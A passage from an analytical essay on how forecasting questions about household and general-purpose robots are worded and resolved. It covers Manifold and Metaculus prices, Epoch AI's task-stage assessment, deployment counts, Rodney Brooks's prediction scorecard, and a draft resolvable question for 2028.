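This rule clearly prevents Barnett from adding a price limit, because the criteria don't mention price. It is less clear whether the robot must be available to customers. One trader argued that it had to be on sale or at least for lease, since otherwise there could be no "high level of satisfaction among users". Another replied that anyone other than the developer would count as a user, whether they rented a robot, hired one for a day or belonged to a small group of selected buyers.

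The second trader has the better argument. Thirty families who borrowed robots for three months would be users, and they could be satisfied or not. Barnett could therefore clarify that a sale isn't necessary, but requiring that ordinary people be able to buy the robot would add a new condition.

Without a price limit, the question could resolve YES long before robots change how most people live. One trader imagined a single working machine that cost $1 million to run, with spare parts at $100,000 each. It might qualify if a few wealthy households tried it and were pleased. But another trader expected manufacturers to rent robots first to restaurants, shops and warehouses, which would pay more per hour. A robot might then be able to do housework for years while nobody produced the required evidence from homes.

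### Barnett's judgement

Barnett can settle most of these doubts at his discretion, and Manifold's moderators would let any defensible decision stand. When the site's founders announced the system, they admitted that a market's creator might be dishonest or that traders might disagree with the result.

The creator of a question that runs for years may also become inactive before it resolves. This happened with another Manifold question, about whether consumers could buy a robot for household chores by the end of 2025. Its creator had been inactive for eight months when the answer was due. Traders gathered links about which robots were on sale and repeatedly asked the moderators to resolve the question. That was a fairly easy case because hardly any robot came close. If Barnett became inactive before 2030 and a robot had met 14 of his 16 conditions, three moderators would have to agree on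 what he had meant.

### A price near 50%

| Date | Chance on Manifold | Traders |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | About 40% | – |
| January 2025 | 67% | 560 |
| July 2025 | 52% | 599 |
| November 2025 | 53% | 636 |
| December 2025 | 49% | 640 |

The January figure comes from Manifold's page at the time, where a trader asked what had changed since August and got no convincing answer. The price then fell by 18 percentage points during a year when companies released a series of impressive robot videos. One trader said it fell because people's timelines for AI in general had lengthened.

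The play money also limits how informative the price is. Someone who thinks the true chance is 30% can buy NO at 51 cents on the dollar and expect to receive 70 cents. That 37% gain is only about 8% a year over four years, and a trader can often do better on questions that resolve next month. Several people who disagreed with the price couldn't move it further. One had run out of capital, and another would have bought YES up to 70% with unlimited funds. A price near 50% may therefore reflect traders' lack of money as much as a balance of opinion.

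Metaculus has a question with almost the same title, but it asks when the robot will be developed. In November 2025, its 53 forecasters had a median of August 2032, with quartiles of April 2029 and June 2038. These figures appeared beside Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), a question about changing nappies. Linear interpolation between the lower quartile and the median gives roughly a 30% chance before 2030, while Manifold stood at 53% in the same month. Details of the rules may explain part of that gap, and 53 people is a small sample. But Metaculus forecasters can express a low probability without tying up money, so their figure is probably the better guide to what informed people believed.

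Forecasters seem to have become more optimistic about robots in 2026. In autumn 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 45% chance that a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video would cost less than $20,000 before 2030. In July 2026, they gave it 74%. The Metaculus question is much easier to satisfy than Barnett's. It sets a price limit, which his doesn't, but many robots already cost less than $20,000, and the site lists "resolution criteria uncertainties" among the factors that make YES more likely. So some of the 74% must come from forecasters expecting the question to be judged leniently.

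### One task at a time

A question about a single task needs far fewer conditions. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* includes folding laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop. An evaluator could test this in an afternoon with some shirts and a stopwatch. It is stricter about speed than Barnett's question, but a machine bolted to a table could pass.

A similar LEGO test, Manifold's *When will a humanoid robot be able to unbox*, requires a robot to unpack a newly released set of at least 5,000 pieces, read the manual and build the model in one continuous attempt. A video from the manufacturer is acceptable evidence. The conditions prevent a company from joining the best parts of several attempts, but they don't limit how often it can try. A robot that averaged about one uncorrected error per 1,700 pieces would finish the set about 5% of the time, and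 would have a 90% chance of at least one success in 45 attempts. The Ferrari kit in Metaculus' general AI question has the same weakness, since one success is enough. Barnett's household robot, by contrast, has to succeed 95% of the time.

Only four people had traded on the LEGO question. Its displayed date of June 2034 is misleading because it is an average, and a small chance of a very late date makes the average later than the median, as with Manifold's AGI clock. The probabilities for individual years add up to 57% by the end of 2029, so the median falls in 2029.

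Even a simple task can produce strange forecasts. In December 2024, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction* was September 2026. By November 2025 the median had moved to March 2027, but the lower quartile was April 2025, which had already passed. Either many of the 219 forecasters had not updated their answers, or they thought a laboratory might already have done it unnoticed.

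However, forecasters don't always expect a robot that does a single task to arrive before a general one. The nappy question requires a robot on sale to the public that can change a baby "reliably and safely" without help. Its median was June 2040 in October 2024 and July 2041 a year later, nine years after the median for a general household robot. Only 18 people had forecast it, but the later date makes sense, because parents would not accept a robot that failed with their baby 5% of the time, and a manufacturer would worry about being sued. Manifold's *Robot Childcare by end of 2030* goes further and requires approval from state and federal regulators in California, which led one trader to call it a question about politics more than about robots.

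The nappy question requires the robot to be on sale, a point that Barnett left open. But it sets no failure rate, so someone would still have to decide what counts as "reliably". A narrow task makes a question easier to judge only if the writer also specifies how well the task must be done.

The coffee test, proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, comes closer to measuring generality with one task. A robot must enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen and make a cup of coffee. This requires it to deal with a new place, but passing would be little evidence that it could also clean the bathroom. Manifold's question on whether a robot capable of passing the test will be created before 2030 stood at 80% in April 2025, though with only 14 traders.

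Barnett's own cook question shows how much the thresholds matter. It covers only cooking, yet its probability on Manifold in September 2025 was 24%, about half that of the household question. The robot has to prepare at least 20 dishes in three kitchens it has never seen, with at most 1% failures and at nearly a professional's speed. The household robot is allowed to fail five times as often and take almost four times as long relative to a person, and it might not have to cook at all. Even the cook question's demonstration would be too small to show that a robot meets the 1% limit, since one that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of cooking 20 dishes in a row without a failure.

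A question could also count how many conditions robots have met. Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae*, a list of one forecaster's questions, includes one that does this for the spread of robots in American homes before 2033. In December 2026, the estimate was 3.77 criteria fulfilled. If Barnett's question worked this way, a robot that could do everything but climb stairs would score 15 out of 16, whereas now it wouldn't be enough for a YES. But repotting a plant would count as much as not setting fire to the kitchen, unless Barnett also weighted the conditions.

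## General-purpose robots at work: counting deployments and tasks

A single robot could settle Barnett's household question, but a forecast of "general-purpose robots deployed doing varied tasks" presumably means many robots, so the obvious way to check it is to count them. The largest count is of factory robots, with 5 million now in use, according to the industry federation's figures in The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026). That count doesn't help because most industrial robots follow a script or a human operator, according to Rivière and Denain's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), an assessment for Epoch AI. One of their examples is an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times.

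The phrase has four parts that each allow a weak and a strong reading.

| Part | Weak reading | Strong reading | A robot that meets only the weak one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | Somebody has ordered or received it | A customer keeps paying for its work | 1X's NEO while it was on preorder |
| Varied tasks | One job with many kinds of object | Several different jobs | Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows products |
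| Autonomous (implied) | It works alone until it has a problem | People rarely step in, on site or remotely | A cleaning robot that often needs a remote operator |
| General-purpose | It works where its makers trained it | It also works in places new to it | Figure's humanoid, loading a dishwasher in a demonstration kitchen |

"Deployed" can refer to several stages. Merritt (2026) reported that customers could preorder the NEO robot or rent it for $499 a month, with a six-month minimum. A count of orders would include a NEO as soon as a customer ordered it. A count of shipments would include it when it left the factory, even if it went to a laboratory. A count of paid use would include it only when it was doing work that somebody paid for.

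Each of the phrase's four parts can be read in two ways, so the phrase has 16 possible meanings. Two forecasters who both say 70% may therefore be predicting different events.

### Fourteen tasks at five stages

Rivière and Denain avoided the phrase "general-purpose robot" and instead chose 14 concrete tasks, looking at whichever robot does each one best, whatever its shape. For each task, they collected separate evidence on reliability, speed, cost and "transfer", which means coping with objects and places that weren't in the training data. They then assigned each task to one of five stages.

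| Stage | What robots have shown | Tasks at that stage in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assembling furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in lab | Most of the abilities, fairly reliably, in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
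| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Delivering food, taking a person through a large building |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking warehouse goods, surveying under water |

Warehouse picking robots have reached production use, although they have to move items of very different weight and fragility with high reliability. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain put the required reliability above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. A warehouse that handles 10,000 items a day would have 100 failures a day at 99% and 10 at 99.9%. Vulcan handles books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed, in an area closed to people, and calls for help when it can't manage an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, unloads heavy boxes apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring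 it to the right place.

The evidence on package sorting comes mainly from one hour of unedited video. Figure's humanoid turned parcels so a scanner could read their barcodes, and flattened plastic packages while handling cardboard more roughly. It was right about 95% of the time but took about four times as long as an average worker, and Figure didn't show it handling other types of package. Rivière and Denain argue that a robot can make up for slowness by working 20 hours a day. At a quarter of human speed, though, it would do only five hours of a person's work in that time, so this robot could not yet replace someone on an eight-hour shift.

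Furniture assembly is much further behind. The robot has to build something like IKEA's NORDKISA dressing table, a model it hasn't trained on, in no more than four times the average human time. In the closest attempt, a robot at Berkeley held planks in place while a person did all the screwing. It could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles.

This method makes it hard to mistake an impressive video for a finished ability, shows where evidence is thin, and is much more informative than an average. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports Stanford's finding that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reports 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts. Both figures can be right because the first covers many chores and the second covers one that robots do well.

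A forecaster would still have trouble turning the stages into a resolvable question. "Reasonable reliability" is not quantified, and each task has its own standard, so a robot may take ten times as long as a person to fold laundry but must deliver food within twice the human time. More importantly, the stages describe tasks rather than robots, so all 14 tasks could reach production with 14 machines that can each do only one.

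### More robots made than put to work

Humanoid production grew tenfold in 2025, but real-world use grew by 10%, according to Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025* (2026). The market research firm found that autonomous, commercially viable deployments were still limited. A forecasting question about robot growth that year would therefore have had a very different answer depending on whether it counted robots made or robots in use.

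Existing deployments are mostly in factories and warehouses, where the surroundings are predictable. According to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Humanoid robot revenue report*, Interact Analysis expects public services to come next, helped by Chinese state programmes, and sees homes as a longer-term prospect. By September 2026 another research firm, Berg Insight, was more upbeat. Its analyst told I-Connect007 that, for the first time, several companies were expanding production, setting up dedicated factories and deploying humanoids at the same time. None of this shows that any one robot does varied work.

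Even the totals vary by source. Berg Insight estimates 16,000 humanoid shipments in 2026. The market forecaster Yole Group modelled about 8,000 sales in 2025. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* says that a shortage of precision gears caps production at roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times the spring 2026 rate, which implies that the spring rate was about 17,000 a year. These figures cover different events and periods, so they don't contradict one another, but the answer to a question with a threshold of 15,000 could depend on which source the question named.

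### Questions about sales, prices and trips

Forecasters have answered several questions about things that are easier to count than varied work. The first four below are on Metaculus, and the last is from LEAP, the expert panel.

| What the question counts | Forecast | How it could come true without a useful general robot |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031 | 3.47 million (October 2025) | People buy remote-controlled or barely useful humanoids |
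| A general-purpose robot under $20,000 that learns new tasks from video, before 2030 | 74% (July 2026) | A cheap humanoid learns a few tasks badly |
| Tesla's humanoid available to US consumers | May 2029 (October 2025) | Tesla sells one that can do very little |
| Commercial robots able to build a PC by themselves | August 2030 | A specialised machine builds PCs and nothing else |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles by the end of 2030 | 20% (experts), 12% (public) | Robotaxis drive, and do no other work |

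The sales forecast in Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), based on estimates from 23 people, looks far too high. Yole Group expects annual sales for all uses to rise from 8,000 in 2025 to 136,000 in 2030. With steady growth, that adds up to about 300,000 over the six years, less than a tenth of what the Metaculus forecasters expected for homes alone. Five full years of production at Epoch's cap would yield 2.5 million. The cap may rise, but for the forecast to be right, it would have to rise soon and most of the robots would have to go to households.

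That question also has a scheduling mistake. It covers sales before 2031 but is due to resolve on 31 December 2029, a year before the period ends. The word "humanoid" is important because manufacturers already make about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners. If the question had said "robots", the answer would be in the tens of millions and would mostly reflect vacuum cleaner sales.

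The price limit in the second question excludes little, since Unitree's R1 humanoid costs around $5,500, according to Recorded Future's *The Future of Humanoid Robotics*. NEO is borderline because it costs $20,000, not "under $20,000", although a customer could rent one for six months for $2,994. So the answer depends on what counts as "general-purpose" and what counts as learning from video.

The second term is loose because it could cover the usual way of training robots. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges explains that someone remotely operates the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings, which he calls "video demonstrations". If these recordings count, many robots already learn from video. The condition is far harder to meet if the robot has to watch a person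 do the task once and then copy it. Under the lenient reading, a $13,500 Unitree robot that the Chinese company MindOn taught to water plants might nearly qualify, although it poured water on the leaves and the floor.

A robot that succeeds once at one of those challenges may still fail at it often. Physical Intelligence's robots soon did many of the tasks, which included turning a key and spreading peanut butter, but their average success rate was about 52%.

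The Tesla forecast, from Metaculus (2024), had quartiles of July 2027 and June 2033. It concerns availability, which a company can achieve by putting a poor product on sale. The PC forecast, from Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, at least concerns an ability. In February, no robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a PC case. But building computers is repetitive factory work, so a manufacturer could automate it with equipment that would be useless elsewhere.

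LEAP devoted one of its surveys before May 2026 to robotics, but its first survey already included a question about robots in paid use. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the measure as the percentage of US ride-hailing trips provided by autonomous vehicles. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the share was 0.27% in late 2024, so the experts' forecast of 20% implies a 74-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about once a year. This share is a good measure of deployment because every trip has a passenger who wanted to go somewhere, but it doesn't measure how many different tasks robots do.

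LEAP's three scenarios for 2030 have the opposite weakness of covering too much at once. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* compares the slow scenario with a forecast by Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley, who expects a general-purpose household humanoid in about 2035. Jonas has a reputation for optimism, yet he seems to expect less than the slow scenario describes. Panelists cast a single vote covering science, software and robots, so they could choose "moderate" because of the software alone.

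Another approach is to count jobs. Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* forecasts employment in physical work up to 2035. Rivière, who also forecasts professionally, comments there that eliminating 7 million jobs would take "a lot of robots". At one robot per job and 500,000 robots a year, replacing that many workers would take 14 years. Robots that work longer hours than people could replace them sooner, but a recession could also cut employment without any robots.

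### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the Roomba maker iRobot, published a list of dated robot predictions. He promised to review it every year until 2050. He labels each prediction NET ("no earlier than" a year), BY (by a year) or NIML ("not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050). The verdicts below come from Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, and a summer update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

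| Robot | Prediction in 2018 | Brooks's verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gets around almost any US home, with steps and clutter | Lab demonstration NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No demonstration yet |
| Gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | Correct, called 18 months early |
| Carries a parcel from the van into the house | Lab demonstration NET 2025, deployment NET 2028 | Deployment date correct, called early; no plausible demonstration yet |
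| Has dexterous hands that are generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |

Brooks usefully fixes dates and separates a laboratory demonstration from a product, and an expensive product from an affordable one. But a "no earlier than" (NET) prediction is wrong only if the robot arrives before the date. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the robot arrives in 2028, in 2060 or never. Brooks nevertheless treats the dates as rough forecasts of arrival. He calls the home robot's 2030 and 2035 dates "in real danger" because progress has been slow, although a late arrival can't make them wrong. Only his prediction about robot hands also gives a latest date.

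He has also narrowed one definition. His 2018 prediction about robots in homes mentions steps, clutter and narrow pathways, but not the robot's shape. In 2026 he excluded small four-legged robots because they are unsafe around children and can do nothing useful in a home except move around. This may be a sensible view of what people want from a home robot, but it also rules out the machines most likely to have contradicted his prediction.

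His most useful addition is a category called "hemming and hawing", for technology that seems to have arrived but depends on people whom customers don't see. Waymo's robotaxis are his main example. Staff can give a car instructions when its software can't determine what to do, and gig workers close doors that passengers have left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit traffic signals, but they sent so many requests for human confirmation at once that stationary cars blocked junctions. An average intervention rate would have given little warning of this, because so many cars needed help on the same day.

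Epoch's Rivière and Denain count robot food delivery as a pilot deployment because the robots bring real orders to paying customers. Brooks objects that each delivery involves at least three people: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can take over. The loader and the customer hardly make the robot less autonomous on the street. The operator might, depending on how often they take over, so a question about autonomous delivery has to set a limit on takeovers.

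Brooks's newest prediction about humanoids would be harder to grade because he specifies no task or failure rate. He expects deployable dexterity to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he says it may still improve markedly, so he will have to decide what counts as pathetic. He also runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, which gives him both unusual expertise and a commercial interest in scepticism about humanoids.

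### The State of AI Report's wrong call

The State of AI Report predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off "as companies struggle to achieve product-market fit" (enough customers who want the product). Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. The State of AI Report calls this its worst recent miss.

Figure raised more than $1 billion of that money at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its valuation 19 months earlier. Without Figure, the total would still have been close to $2 billion, and the prediction would still have failed.

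State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* explains that the forecasters treated two questions as one. They had good reasons to doubt that humanoids would soon be useful, but wrongly assumed that investors would wait for proof. The post recommends specifying whether a robotics forecast is about technical capability, repeat deployment, the economics of each robot or investors' appetite. It also lists what to watch, including whether customers renew their contracts and how often people have to intervene.

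The diagnosis seems right, and it applies equally to optimists. Someone who expected useful humanoids in 2025 could cite the $3 billion as confirmation, although it shows only what investors hoped. The prediction could at least be graded, because its claim about investment could be checked against a public figure. If it had predicted only "struggling", the forecasters could probably have claimed they were right.

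### A draft question for 2028

Here is a version of "general-purpose robots deployed doing varied tasks by the end of 2028" that somebody could resolve.

| Clause | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Robot | One commercial model. All counted robots run the same software, apart from maps and settings |
| Sites | At least 20 buildings. In at least five of them, the maker collected no training data before installing the robot |
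| Paying customers | At least 10 organisations independent of the maker, each of which has paid for six months' use |
| Distinct tasks | Between 1 October and 31 December 2028, each counted robot does at least five tasks, at least 20 times each. They come from at least two of these kinds of work: cleaning, laundry, moving goods, assembly, food preparation. Tasks are distinct if they involve different objects and produce a different result |
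| Interventions | People help, on site or remotely, in at most 5% of task runs. A failed run counts as one that needed help |
| Evidence | An evaluator whom the maker doesn't pay watches 100 consecutive runs at each of five sites drawn at random, checks payments and operators' logs, and reports by 30 June 2029 |
| Resolver and fallback | The administrators of the host site. If there is no report, three roboticists named in advance decide from customers' records. If they can't confirm 20 sites, the answer is NO |

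The evaluator would watch 500 runs, which would take about 83 hours at ten minutes a run. If runs are independent, a robot that truly needs help on 3% of runs would have a more than 99% chance of passing, and one that needs help on 8% would have a less than 1% chance.

Testing robots is normally expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* cites the price of hardware and the work of resetting the scene after each attempt. A working site has less need to reset the scene because new dirty dishes or parcels keep arriving. The same post describes a leaderboard where some teams volunteered to compare robots but often didn't finish their assigned evaluations, which is a reason to require consecutive runs and an outside evaluator.

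Ten customers is a low threshold for an industry. Brooks argued in August 2026 that scaling up is far harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers, so a YES would mark the start of useful general robots, not their widespread use.

### Two deployments that test the draft

Loki Robotics' cleaning robot is the closest to being general-purpose of the deployments in Epoch's assessment. DYNA Robotics' folding robot has a better record, but only at one kind of work.

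| Clause | Loki | DYNA |
|---|---|---|
| Sites and customers | Campuses and offices, for more than six months | A laundry, with towels from ten commercial clients |
| New places | Several buildings | Demonstrations in a lobby, a car park and an exhibition hall |
| Distinct tasks | About three: cleaning, taking out rubbish, loading a dishwasher | One: folding |
| Interventions | Many unusual cases needed remote control | None in a 24-hour test |
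| Verdict | NO, but closest | NO |

To qualify, Loki's robot would need to do at least two more tasks, one of them outside cleaning, with far less remote help. The draft also fails to address speed. The robot took roughly ten times as long as a person to take out rubbish, and at that pace it would do about 48 minutes of human work in an eight-hour shift. Customers wouldn't normally pay for that, so the payment clause should exclude very slow robots. However, a maker could get around the clause by charging a token fee. A minimum payment of $2,500 per robot over the six months would prevent this and still admit a robot rented at NEO's price.

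DYNA's robot folded more than 200,000 towels in three months, with 99% acceptable. In the 24-hour test it folded over 850 napkins, about one every 100 seconds, with a 99.4% success rate. This is stronger evidence of useful work than exists for almost any humanoid, but the question should still exclude it. Under the draft, folding towels and folding napkins are the same task because the result is the same. If the clause used "or" instead of "and", towels, napkins and shirts would count as three tasks. DYNA could then reach five by adding sheets and trousers, and would need only one task from another kind of work.

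The ten clients seem to be businesses whose towels went through one laundry, so a careless resolver might count ten customers when only the laundry had a robot. The draft should also define a customer as the organisation that pays for the robot and has it on its premises.

A forecasting site could also ask the question with different numbers, as the AI Forecasting Dictionary suggests for its definitions. If only the required number of tasks per robot changed, a forecaster might give 85% for one task, 30% for three and 8% for five. Those answers would show that the forecaster expects robots to be widely deployed by 2028, but to do few tasks each.
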